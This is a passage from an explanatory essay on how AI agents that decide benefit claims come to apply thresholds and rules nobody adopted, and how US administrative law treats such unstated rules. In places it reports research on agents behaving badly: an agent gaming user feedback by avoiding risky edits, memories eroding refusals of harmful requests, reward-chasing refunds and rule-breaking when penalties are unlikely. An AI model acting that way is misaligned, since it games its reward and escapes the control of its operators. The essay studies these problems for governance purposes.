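# When an AI agent's operating thresholds become unreviewed binding policy

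## AI agents, operating thresholds and the legal idea of a rule

An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps or many cases with limited human direction. When an organisation uses one to decide many similar cases, its decisions can settle into patterns, such as delaying claims that score above a threshold or counting a particular fact against applicants. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, has long dealt with such patterns among human officials. The legal dispute is over when an informal guideline or a settled habit binds people so firmly that the government body should have put it through public procedure first.

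In this invented example, a state agency that pays unemployment benefits has an AI agent process incoming claims and tells it to hold those "that look suspicious". Six months later, the agent holds every claim with a risk score above 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1, and treats any change of address in the past 30 days as suspicious. Nobody adopted either rule, and neither appears in a regulation, manual or memo. If a claimant loses her job, gives up her flat and moves in with her sister, the agent will hold her payment because she recently changed address.

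The state agency is the AI agent's operator, the organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. The figure 0.30 is an operating threshold, a cut-off that determines which action follows. Both the threshold and the address rule are accumulated rules, which the agent came to apply through use, tuning or memory without anyone adopting them as policy.

### What an AI agent is

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, but the working definitions overlap. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists as common features some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a goal that a user sets. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, required autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals, direct action on an environment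 through software tools, and the ability to handle under-specified instructions. The invented claims agent would not qualify for the index, which excludes specialised and in-house systems, but it does act on an under-specified instruction, which is the property that matters here. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) contrasts language models as "copilots", which produce content on request, with agents as "autopilots", which act. The agent in the example stops payment on a doubtful claim, whereas a copilot might draft a letter about it.

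A decision rule could be in any of three parts of such a system. The instructions are commands in ordinary language that set the agent's role and limits. The model is the trained network that interprets those commands and plans the steps. The memory is stored information that the model can use later, such as notes on earlier claims.

Someone looking for the address rule could read the agent's instructions and, usually, its memory. Most deployed agents keep memory in stores outside the model that people can inspect, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), and *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes such stores as explicit and updatable. The model itself is much harder to search because its knowledge is spread across billions of numerical parameters, called weights. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this makes it difficult to establish why a model behaved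 as it did or to change one piece of its knowledge selectively. A reviewer can therefore read and delete an address rule stored as a note, but a tendency in the weights may show only in the pattern of held claims.

The wording of the instructions largely determines how much the agent has to fill in. IMDA distinguishes an agent that follows a detailed operating procedure from one told to use its own judgment, and notes that most business deployments mix fixed rules with some autonomy. The instruction "hold claims that look suspicious" leaves the agent to fill in the content of the rule. If the state agency had written "hold claims above 0.30" instead, the cut-off would have been the agency's own choice, with an author and a date.

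Loose supervision of this kind is plausible. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) cites a survey of UK public-service professionals in which 45% reported generative AI in use in their area of work and 32% reported clear guidance on using it. Kozachek and Srivastava also ran ten language models as agents on the files of four simulated public services, including a city's participatory budget and a hospital's ward planning. The files contained problems that the simulated team had authority to resolve, such as overdue reviews and gaps in the data. One prompt read "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the models opened the relevant records in 90% of runs but worked on one of the problems in only 3.1%. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on a problem in 87% of its runs, and in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

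So the invented agent, which acts freely on a vague instruction, is unlike most of the models in that panel. But the panel's models were mostly small or older. Nothing in the simulated offices changed except through the agent's own edits, so the experiment cannot show whether thresholds build up over six months of live cases. It does suggest that the choice of model strongly affects what an agent does with an open instruction, and few operators would think of that choice as a policy decision.

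### Rules, discretion and the front line

A rule fixes in advance what follows from a given fact. For example, a score of 0.31 means a hold, whoever the claimant is. Discretion lets the decision-maker weigh each case and choose. Rules are easy to apply and treat like cases alike, but they work badly in cases their makers did not foresee. Discretion can allow for a claimant who is staying at her sister's flat, but two similar claimants may get different answers.

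*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public, describes how reformers of public services try to limit front-line discretion at one time and widen it at another. Discretion never disappears, because much of the work is too complicated to script and calls for judgment about people. Long rulebooks do not remove it either. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could be expected to follow only the basic ones.

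Officials with this much latitude still do not weigh every case from scratch. They have more cases than time, so they develop shortcuts and learn to process people by category. Managers often have not approved these shortcuts, and some shortcuts contradict the agency's stated policy. Lipsky's paradox is that the agency may still depend on them, because the work would not get done otherwise.

This leads to the book's central thesis, that the decisions of front-line workers, their routines and their coping devices "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, a statute may promise benefits to anyone who loses a job through no fault of their own, but if clerks habitually set aside every form with a new address on it, then on this view that habit is the policy for people who have just moved.

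Lipsky did not expect machines to take over this work, and wrote that we are "not prepared as a society to abandon decisions about people" to them. According to the research Kozachek and Srivastava recount, earlier waves of automation mostly moved discretion from the front line into the design of systems. Agents built on language models instead exercise discretion themselves, case by case, without a caseworker's professional norms, accountability or local knowledge.

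Lipsky's thesis applies only partly to AI agents. Its account of effects still holds, since a claimant with a score of 0.31 waits for her money whether a clerk or an AI agent applies the cut-off. But Lipsky's workers simplify because they are overloaded, sometimes in danger, and protective of their autonomy. An AI agent may share their vague goals, but it doesn't work under the same pressures, so its accumulated rules need a different explanation. Scale also differs. Clerks' habits vary, so a claimant who is unlucky with one clerk might have done better with another. A single agent can apply the same cut-off to every claim in the state, which makes its habit closer to a rule than any one clerk's.

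### Rules and orders in US administrative law

In American administrative law, a legislature passes a statute that creates a programme and delegates the power to run it to an agency, which here always means a government body. The agency then makes rules for the future or decides individual cases. For federal agencies, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs both activities. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* sets out the Act's definitions, which are in section 551 of title 5 of the US Code. "Rule making" is the process for formulating, amending or repealing a rule. "Adjudication" is the process for arriving at an order, which is a final disposition in any matter other than rule making. Holding one claim is a step in deciding a case, but holding every claim above 0.30 looks like following a rule. In the example, that rule grew out of the daily work of deciding cases,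 without any rule making.

Section 551(4) defines a rule as all or part of an "agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect", provided that it is "designed to implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy" or describes the agency's organisation, procedure or practice requirements. This definition is wide because it does not depend on whether the statement is published, what the agency calls it, or whether it has the force of law. The 0.30 cut-off has general applicability, because it applies to every claimant, and future effect, because it will apply to later claims. But the definition also requires a statement, made by an agency and designed to do something with law or policy. Nobody at the state agency stated the cut-off, and it is doubtful that anybody designed it. An unwritten pattern in an AI agent's decisions therefore fits this part of the definition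 poorly, even though it easily meets the requirements of applicability and future effect.

Many rules in this wide sense need no public procedure. Section 553 makes notice and comment the default, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule and considers public comments before the rule takes effect. The section then exempts interpretive rules, in which an agency sets out what an existing statute or regulation already requires, and policy statements, in which it announces how it means to use its discretion. Together these two are called guidance. Also exempt are rules on an agency's internal organisation and procedure, and rules for which the agency finds good cause to skip the procedure. The rules that still need notice and comment are mainly legislative rules, which have the force of law. They are not easy to tell from guidance, and courts have had to develop tests for doing so. ACUS,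 the federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, observed in its Recommendation 76-5 that guidance is at times barely distinguishable from the rules that need comment.

Section 553 also exempts matters of "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts". A federal benefits agency might therefore not need to go through notice and comment under that section, even for a plainly binding rule, unless another law required it.

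The invented agency is a state body, and the federal Act covers only authorities of the United States government. The state's own procedure act would govern, and its definition of a rule can differ from the federal one. The Maine Secretary of State's *I Am Looking for Information About Rulemaking* quotes Maine's definition, which expressly includes standards and statements of policy, but only those that courts can enforce or that the agency intends them to enforce. What an agency calls a statement does not settle whether it is a rule. Federal doctrine is therefore a guide to the unemployment example, but a state court could reach a different result.

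### What notice and comment is for

The notice of a proposed rule must give the legal authority for the rule and either its terms or a description of the issues. Since 2023 it must also give the web address of a plain-language summary of at most 100 words. The public then typically has thirty days to send in written data, views or arguments (Corcoran 2023, *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*). The agency publishes a concise statement of basis and purpose with the final rule. It must respond only to significant comments, meaning those that would require a change in the rule or cast doubt on its reasonableness, and a court can set the rule aside if the agency does not.

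These procedures are meant partly to make rules more accurate, because commenters know things the agency does not. If the state agency had proposed the address rule openly, a legal-aid office might have pointed out that people who lose their income often have to move.

Participation is a second purpose. Agency officials are unelected, and public comment gives people some say in the rules that govern them. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) credits public participation with improving the quality and legitimacy of decisions. Corcoran adds a more personal benefit, which the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg calls the "right to be taken seriously". It matters to a citizen that the government considers and answers an objection, even if it then rejects it. In practice, however, significant rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency drew an average of only 25 comments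 in 1989, and regulated businesses filed the great majority of comments in the rulemakings that researchers examined at three federal agencies. People waiting for unemployment benefits are unlikely to fare better against organised interests, so participation is probably not the best reason to want public procedure for a fraud threshold.

Accountability is a stronger reason for requiring procedure. Courts can test an agency's published reasons, and voters can object to them. Procedural requirements also make up for what overseers do not know about the substance, a point that *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* takes from administrative law and applies to the oversight of AI. A judge who does not know whether 0.30 is the right number can still review the agency's reasons for choosing it, but for an accumulated rule the agency has given no reasons to review.

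The last purpose is fair warning. A substantive rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, which gives people time to adjust. A claimant who knew of the address rule could send proof of her move with her claim. The usual argument for keeping such criteria secret is that a fraudster who knew them could send forged papers. Section 553 also lets any interested person petition to repeal a rule, but this is of little use to someone who does not know the rule exists.

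### AI in the writing of regulations

Much of the recent writing on AI and rulemaking is about agencies using AI to prepare regulations. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI could make federal agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Corcoran's article mainly covers software that sorts and summarises comments when they arrive in bulk, as in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million on net neutrality. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes chatbots that would explain a proposed rule to lay people and help them comment on it. All of this assumes a proposed rule and a public proceeding in which people can challenge it. The unemployment example has neither, because the AI agent only decides claims and the rule is a by-product of those decisions.

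Three questions remain about the 0.30 cut-off and the address rule. First, does either count as a rule if nobody stated it? Second, if it does, is it binding, meaning that the agent applies it so consistently, and with so little room for argument, that it works as a rule whatever anyone calls it? Third, if it is binding, what procedure does the operator owe the people whose claims it holds: advance notice, public comment, regular review, or a chance to challenge the rule before someone with the power to change it?

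## How an agent comes to have decision rules that nobody adopted

The 0.30 cut-off in the unemployment example determines how many honest claimants the state agency will delay to stop one fraudulent payment, though it looks like a technical setting. Nobody at the agency has considered that tradeoff.

### The value judgment in a cut-off

Anyone can work out the exchange from the number itself. Write p for the probability that a claim is fraudulent, and assume that the agent's score is calibrated, which means that of all the claims scored 0.30, about 30% really are fraudulent. Write C_wrong for the cost of holding an honest claim, such as unpaid rent, and C_miss for the cost of paying a fraudulent one. Holding a claim does harm only if the claimant is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. Paying does harm only if the claim is fraudulent, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Holding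 is the cheaper course when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_wrong

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. Someone who knows only t can calculate the ratio C_wrong / C_miss, which equals t / (1 − t). At a threshold of 0.30, the ratio is 0.30/0.70, so a wrongful hold counts 0.43 times as much as a missed fraud. At 0.10, it counts 0.11 times as much.

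Suppose someone lowers the threshold from 0.30 to 0.10, and 800 claims lie between the two, with an average p of 0.18. The change catches about 144 more frauds (800 × 0.18) and wrongly holds the other 656 claims, which are honest. At the old weight of 0.43, those 656 wrongful holds are as bad as 281 missed frauds, so the change does more harm than good. At the new weight of 0.11, they are only as bad as 73 missed frauds, so the change looks worthwhile. Better data would not settle which weight is right, because two people could agree on every figure about the claims and still disagree about how bad it is for someone to miss a month's rent.

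The formula assumes that every wrongful hold has the same cost, although a claimant with savings can wait longer than one without, and that correct decisions have no cost. It also assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that 30% of claims scored 0.30 are fraudulent. If fraud declines until only 12% of those claims are fraudulent, the same cut-off counts a wrongful hold as 0.14 of a missed fraud, though nobody has changed the setting. Rules without a numerical threshold also imply a weighting. If 5% of claimants who have just moved are fraudulent, an agent that holds all their claims counts a wrongful hold as no more than about a twentieth of a missed fraud.

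Commercial software already runs on learned boundaries of this kind. The coding tool Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays the prediction only when its confidence is high enough. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the model behind Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that the company trains it on which suggestions users accept and reject. According to ZenML, which publishes case studies of deployed AI, the training taught the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeded a target threshold, and each cycle of collecting data and deploying a new model took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model showed 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28%. Somebody at the company may have made the value judgment of setting the target, but nobody picked the particular suggestions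 that fell below it. This hardly matters when the worst result is a distracting or missing suggestion, but the same arrangement could determine who gets paid in a given week.

### Settings, wording and the choice of model

An agent can acquire a rule in several ways, some of which leave more for a later reader to find than others. Nearly all the experiments on them use benchmarks, which are prepared sets of test tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists work on agent memory based on material such as matched prompts and samples of memory use. None of the experiments below was run in a government agency, and many had a known right answer to score against, which a benefits office seldom has.

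The most ordinary way is for a person to change a setting. A contractor notices that the fraud investigators have little to do and lowers the threshold for holding a claim from 0.30 to 0.10 in a configuration file. A version log may record the date and the contractor's login. Other engineers can read the file and the log, but claimants and most caseworkers can't. Neither contains the judgment that a wrongful hold now counts for about a quarter of what it did before, because the contractor was trying to keep the investigators busy and never made that judgment.

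The wording of an instruction and the choice of model are settings too. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company chat. The assistant had to pick one of five suppliers, and its instructions included an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The two certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others and took longer to deliver. When the instructions stated that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time. Adding a $2,400 fine that was unlikely to be imposed cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34% but left Grok 4.1 Fast's at 100%. Across all conditions, which were the same for every model, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. Neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions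 of their training predicted a model's compliance.

An operator that swaps one model for another may therefore change the effective rule without changing any written instruction, and its records will show only a software upgrade. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, since it used one invented purchase in which obeying the regulation meant a worse deal on price, quality and delivery. A log of the agent's reasoning would usually have helped a reviewer, because in 96% of more than 6,000 violations the agent mentioned the regulation it was breaking in its stated reasoning.

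### Notes and playbooks

Many agents write notes for their own later use. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one component attempts a task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into short entries in a "playbook". Each entry has an identifier, content such as a strategy or a common mistake, and counters for how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. On later tasks, the agent reads the playbook along with its instructions. In the claims office, an entry might read "New address in past 30 days: often fraudulent, hold", with a helpful count of 40.

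Operators have good reason to want a playbook. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, a playbook raised an agent's average score from 42.4% to 59.4% with no change to the model's weights. An engineer can also give the playbook to a different model, because its entries are in ordinary language. If all accumulated rules were written this way, an engineer could find them mostly by reading the playbook.

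But notes lose detail when an agent rewrites them. Zhang and colleagues studied an older method in which a model rewrote its entire memory at each step. In one rewrite, the memory shrank from 18,282 tokens (roughly, word fragments) to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no notes. Their own system makes small edits to avoid this. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a slower problem, semantic drift, in which stored knowledge becomes less accurate as the agent repeatedly summarises it. An agent may also keep a rule but lose its exception. "Hold recent movers unless they have moved in with family" can become "hold recent movers", and someone reading the shorter note can't tell that there was an exception.

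The operator's own policies can disappear in the same way. Long-running agents compress their history to save space. Chen (2026) found in *Governance Decay* that this compression drops standing instructions that the agent had reliably obeyed while they were visible. The effect was 8.3 times larger for soft organisational policies than for hard safety norms. "Give people who have just moved the benefit of the doubt" would be a soft organisational policy. Chen's remedy is to pin the policies so that compression cannot remove them. Pinning took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%, although Chen reports cases where it fails.

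Notes also depend on the quality of the feedback behind them. The playbook in Zhang and colleagues' system could worsen its performance when it had neither correct answers nor another reliable signal, such as whether code ran. When the agent learned on the go without correct answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% on a test of labelling terms in financial documents, though it rose from 67.5% to 78.5% on a test of financial calculations. A benefits office looks more like the case where accuracy fell, because it rarely learns whether a held claimant was honest unless someone investigates, and it may never learn about the fraudulent claims it paid.

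An agent may apply a rule that does not appear in its notes, even when the notes are complete and accurate. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored harmless facts about a user's private life and then gave the agent an unrelated professional task. One scenario tested whether an agent with a memory that the user likes to skim novels would set data checking to "quick" instead of "comprehensive" when merging a large product catalogue. Across 105 scenarios, such memories moved 38% to 83% of the critical settings to a worse value, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. All eight models showed the effect. In a test based on the design of a real project-management tool, memories of a thrifty user lowered the priority of a fraud problem from high to low.

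A reviewer of such a memory would find a remark about novels and nothing about data checks. Some memory software made this worse by storing the preference as a general directive and discarding the context that showed where it applied. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, the memories shifted internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to behave that way. The rates are high partly because the researchers refined the scenarios over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. But the effect does not depend on shared wording. When the researchers moved the memories to other scenarios that had no vocabulary in common with them, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of the original effect and GPT-5.4 kept 41%.

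### Imitation of past cases

Many systems store past cases whole, including the input and what the agent did, and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for each new case. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a new case resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the output in that earlier case. They call this experience-following, and it works somewhat like precedent, except that the stored cases don't include written reasons.

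A threshold could move this way without anyone deciding to move it. Suppose the agent once held a claim scored 0.31. When a similar claim scored 0.29 comes in, the agent retrieves the earlier case and holds this one too, and the new hold then serves as an example for a claim at 0.27. An engineer can read every one of these cases in the store, but the threshold isn't recorded there. To see it, someone would have to plot the decisions against the scores.

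Xiong and colleagues compared four ways of filling the memory in three agents: one that answered questions about health records, one that planned a car's path and one that classified network attacks. The agents ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The figures are success rates.

| What the memory kept | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
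| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that an automatic check approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Keeping every case was the worst policy for all three agents. An error in a retrieved case tends to reappear in the new one, which then joins the memory and passes the error on. The best policy needs the right answers, which the claims office mostly lacks, so its agent would probably be using one of the policies in the middle two rows. Removing cases that were judged to have served badly as examples raised the network agent's score from 63.3% to 67.7% when the judge knew the right answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when the judge was another model. Whoever writes the deletion rule is choosing which precedents the agent will follow, probably without thinking of it that way.

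An agent can build up a general tendency instead of a specific threshold. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let seven models build up memories from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. On one web benchmark, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful requests before it had any memories and 50% afterwards. Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 17% to 23%. To test whether longer prompts alone could explain the rise, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful requests, compared with 51% when it had memories that grew during use. The researchers attribute the rise to stored cases that show how to complete a task but never when to decline one. Memories of refusals reduced the problem, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

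Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger shift. They gave a coding agent notes it had distilled from fixing ordinary software bugs, and its refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In both experiments each memory was harmless on its own, so a reviewer checking them one by one would have found nothing to object to. Neither experiment involved benefit claims, but they give some reason to expect that an agent whose memory consists mainly of holds would lean towards holding.

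### Approvals, ratings and silence

Agents can also learn from how people react to them. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service desk for 100 rounds, with models playing the customer, the service agent and the person who rated each reply. The ratings and comments went into the service agent's memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave the agent ten test requests and counted its inappropriate answers. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. In the logs, the researchers found that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and come to associate refunds with high ratings. Nobody had adopted a generous refund policy, and the memory would have contained only an accurate record of one request, the refund and its rating.

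This was one scenario with one older model, and with ten test requests, a single changed answer moves the rate by ten percentage points. A broader test used 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a handful of past experiences that the researchers wrote. Adding these memories raised the average rate of inappropriate behavior across seven models from zero to 71.8%. The design made this result more likely. The service agent's instructions, for example, defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, and its memory listed how often each action had achieved it. But many real service desks use satisfaction scores, and a state agency that scored its agent on frauds caught would risk a similar result.

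Shao and colleagues then instructed the agent to use the memories only for reference and to decide independently, and the rate fell to 51.4%. In administrative law terms, they told it to treat its memory as guidance.

In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of biased feedback. They mixed sound memories with misleading ones, which were mostly accurate but left out a caveat, shifted a decision threshold or generalised too far. Over three rounds, a simulated user criticised safe answers that had drawbacks and praised risky shortcuts. On tasks with software tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 73.5% to 94.0% with this feedback, and from 75.9% to 84.3% without it. Since the rate was already above 70% in the first round, most of the unsafe behaviour came from the planted memories. The experiment is therefore better evidence that feedback entrenches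 bad rules than that it creates them.

Feedback can change the model's weights as well as its memory. Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of live users. In a comparison of versions, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to avoid bad marks in ways the company had not intended. Daily Dose of Data Science recounts that it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, so it made fewer edits. In response, Cursor changed how the training rewarded such questions.

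Nobody at Cursor adopted the decision rule "When an edit looks risky, ask instead." The company could read its reward formula and training data, but the rule was in the weights and showed only in what the agent did. Such changes can also be slow. When Shao and colleagues had two small models train on coding problems they had made themselves, safety declined steadily over 200 steps, whereas the change in the refund case was sudden. An operator that checks a sample of decisions each month might notice a steady decline in time, but a sudden change could affect a month of claims before the next check.

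An agent may learn from feedback that doesn't reflect anyone's opinion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion setup that records a rejection if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds. A claims system might instead treat inaction as approval, recording a hold as correct if the claimant does not appeal within 30 days. The agent would then learn to hold more claims like those of people who gave up or never received the letter.

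Approvals by staff have a similar weakness. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, doubt that reviewers provide meaningful oversight when they have a lot of context to absorb and little time, and suggest that their approval may be a rubber stamp. If the system learns from approvals, it will treat a caseworker's hasty approval as agreement. Overrides are more informative because someone had to disagree, but they take more work, so the record will probably contain too few of them.

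### One memory for many copies

A large operator may run many copies of an agent with a shared memory, so each can use what the others record. The store holds the same notes, cases and ratings as before, and the same engineers can read it. But they may not be able to tell which copy wrote an entry, or in what circumstances, unless the system records that separately. Suppose a fraud ring in one county uses rented addresses, and the copy that handles that county writes the note about recent movers. The next morning, following that note, another copy puts on hold the claims of people in a university town whose leases have just ended.

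Direct evidence on this route is thin. Zhang and colleagues list the ability to share playbooks between models as an advantage. Kaptein and colleagues, who report no experiments, point out that agents which share workspaces affect one another, so an operator has to look across all of them to find some violations. Shao and colleagues give a small example of a single agent reusing a rule where it didn't fit. The agent built a tool to find personal information in customer data, using a fixed list of what counted as personal, such as names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical data, and the tool failed to remove ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

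A shared memory also removes a warning sign. If each copy kept its own notes, a manager might notice that one was holding twice as many claims as the rest and ask why. When all the copies read the same note, their hold rates rise together, and the manager can compare them only with past rates.

### Self-revision and undoing a rule

Some agents can alter their own instructions and tools as well as their memories. According to Kaptein and colleagues, an agent that can run code may write new functions, edit its own prompts or create lasting tools, but most agents now deployed in businesses cannot run code freely. In other systems, an automatic search makes the revisions. Shao and colleagues used such a search to improve an agent's procedure for coding tasks over 20 rounds. The resulting procedure was to write three independent answers and combine them into one, and an inspector could have read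 all of it without seeing a problem. Yet refusals of malicious requests dropped from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the combining step favoured the most detailed answer, and refusals contain little detail.

Restoring an agent's old instructions does not necessarily undo the effects of a bad revision. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this with an agent whose written self-description stressed care and uncertainty. Tallam replaced the description with one that stressed quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories under it, and then restored the original while leaving the memories in place. A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers showed the decisive style, on tasks that included handling a suspicious payment. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the change and fell only to 5.4 after the original text was restored, so 68% of the shift (3.4 of 5.0 points)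 remained.

The experiment had five tasks and one family of models, so the exact share means little. Still, the result fits what Xiong and Zhao found about the influence of stored cases. It also suggests that comparing an agent's instructions before and after an incident is a poor way to check whether its behavior has changed, since the agent in Tallam's test behaved differently even though the two instruction files were identical.

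Comparing behaviour is a better check. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a way to measure the effect of a single memory by comparing paired runs that differ in that memory. The score covers both the agent's next action, including its choice of tool, the settings and the order of its steps, and the consequences for security and the task. In the claims office, an engineer could rerun last month's claims with and without the note about recent movers and count the holds that change. That would reveal the note's effect whatever its wording. It would not work for a rule in the weights, because there is no note to remove. The engineer would instead need an earlier copy of the model, if the operator had kept one. Even then, the comparison would produce a list of claims that the two versions treat differently, and someone would still have to work out the rule from that list.

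## Legislative rules and guidance: the legal distinction

Suppose an engineer at the state agency reruns last month's claims and finds that the AI agent holds everything scored above 0.30. The agency now knows its rule and could write it down. Under federal law, three exemptions in section 553 would largely determine whether the agency should have consulted the public first. They cover "general statements of policy", "interpretative rules" (most lawyers now write "interpretive") and "rules of agency organization, procedure, or practice". A legislative rule fits none of the three, and judges often call it a "substantive" rule.

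The Act defines none of these categories. Courts often start from the Attorney General's 1947 manual. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, did so in *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety & Health Administration* (1993). The manual defines both kinds of guidance as statements that an agency issues to advise the public, but nobody advised claimants of the 0.30 cut-off.

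### Policy statements

In the early 1970s the United States was short of natural gas, and pipeline companies could not supply all their customers at times of peak demand. Some planned to honour existing contracts, and others to favour the most efficient uses of the gas. In January 1973 the Federal Power Commission, which regulated them, issued Order No. 467 without inviting comments. This "Statement of Policy" ranked customers by how they used gas instead of by their contracts. The Commission intended to follow the ranking unless a pipeline company showed that a different plan would serve the public better. Pipeline customers challenged the order in court. Electricity generators had particular reason to object because the Commission had ranked them low. Few pipeline companies minded, since in a shortage they could sell all their gas anyway.

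The D.C. Circuit ruled against the customers in *Pacific Gas and Electric Company v. Federal Power Commission* (1974), where Judge MacKinnon compared a policy statement to a press release. An agency can make binding policy by issuing a substantive rule after public procedure, or by deciding a case that becomes a precedent. A policy statement only announces what the agency hopes to do, so it does not create a "binding norm". In later proceedings, people can dispute whether a substantive rule fits the facts and whether the agency should waive it, but generally not whether the policy is sound. An agency that relies on a policy statement has to defend the policy "just as if the policy statement had never been issued".

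In the claims office, a woman with a score of 0.31 might argue that the software misread her file and that her score should be 0.28. She could argue this even if the 0.30 cut-off were a substantive rule. If the cut-off is only a policy statement, she can also argue that 0.30 is too low, and the agency has to answer with evidence and reasons.

The court accepted Order No. 467 as a policy statement because the Commission had left both kinds of argument open. The Commission called the ranking a plan that it "proposes to implement", promised interested parties a chance to challenge the policy in each case, and left the outcome for each pipeline to further proceedings. The court contrasted the order with regulations in a 1942 Supreme Court case, under which the Federal Communications Commission would refuse licences to stations with certain network contracts. That commission had also likened its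 regulations to a press release. But stations cancelled their network contracts as soon as the regulations came out, and the Supreme Court held that the regulations had the effect of a substantive rule.

Because the Commission skipped public comment, nobody outside it had tested the ranking, so the court thought judges should defer to the ranking less than to a rule. The court also saw a benefit in publishing the ranking, because without Order No. 467 the Commission could have approved the same plans one at a time "under a secret policy". An accumulated rule is more like that secret policy than like the published order.

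The ranking may have been less open to challenge in practice than in principle. Transwestern, a pipeline company, proposed priorities that followed the order almost word for word, and the Commission approved them. A company that wanted approval had a strong reason to copy the plan that the Commission preferred. When gas consumers challenged the order again in *Pacific Lighting Service Company v. Federal Power Commission*, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, still called it a policy statement. A court that asks only whether people may object can therefore miss how strongly a guideline influences what they do.

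### The action level for aflatoxin

The D.C. Circuit later had to classify a numerical cut-off that worked much like an AI agent's operating threshold. Aflatoxins are toxic by-products of moulds that grow on corn and other crops. They cause cancer in laboratory animals, and producers cannot avoid them entirely. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) document *Action Levels for Aflatoxins in Animal Feeds*, the agency set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion for all foods in 1969, based on what it could measure and its aim of keeping exposure as low as possible. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s then showed that certain farm animals could safely eat more. Sellers could expect FDA to leave them alone if their corn stayed below the action level, but they risked enforcement proceedings if it went above.

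A group of consumer organisations and private citizens sued in 1980, arguing that FDA had made a legislative rule without notice and comment. They also objected to FDA sometimes letting producers blend contaminated corn with clean corn until the mixture fell below the limit. They lost in the trial court, but in 1985 the D.C. Circuit ruled for them on a different ground, that the food statute required a formal regulation. The appeals court reached the question of notice and comment only after the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1986 and sent the case back.

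FDA maintained that action levels "do not bind courts, food producers or FDA". In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit found that the action level failed a two-part test from an earlier case. Under that test, a policy statement must have no present binding effect, meaning that it does not itself impose rights or obligations. It must also genuinely leave the agency and its officials free to exercise discretion.

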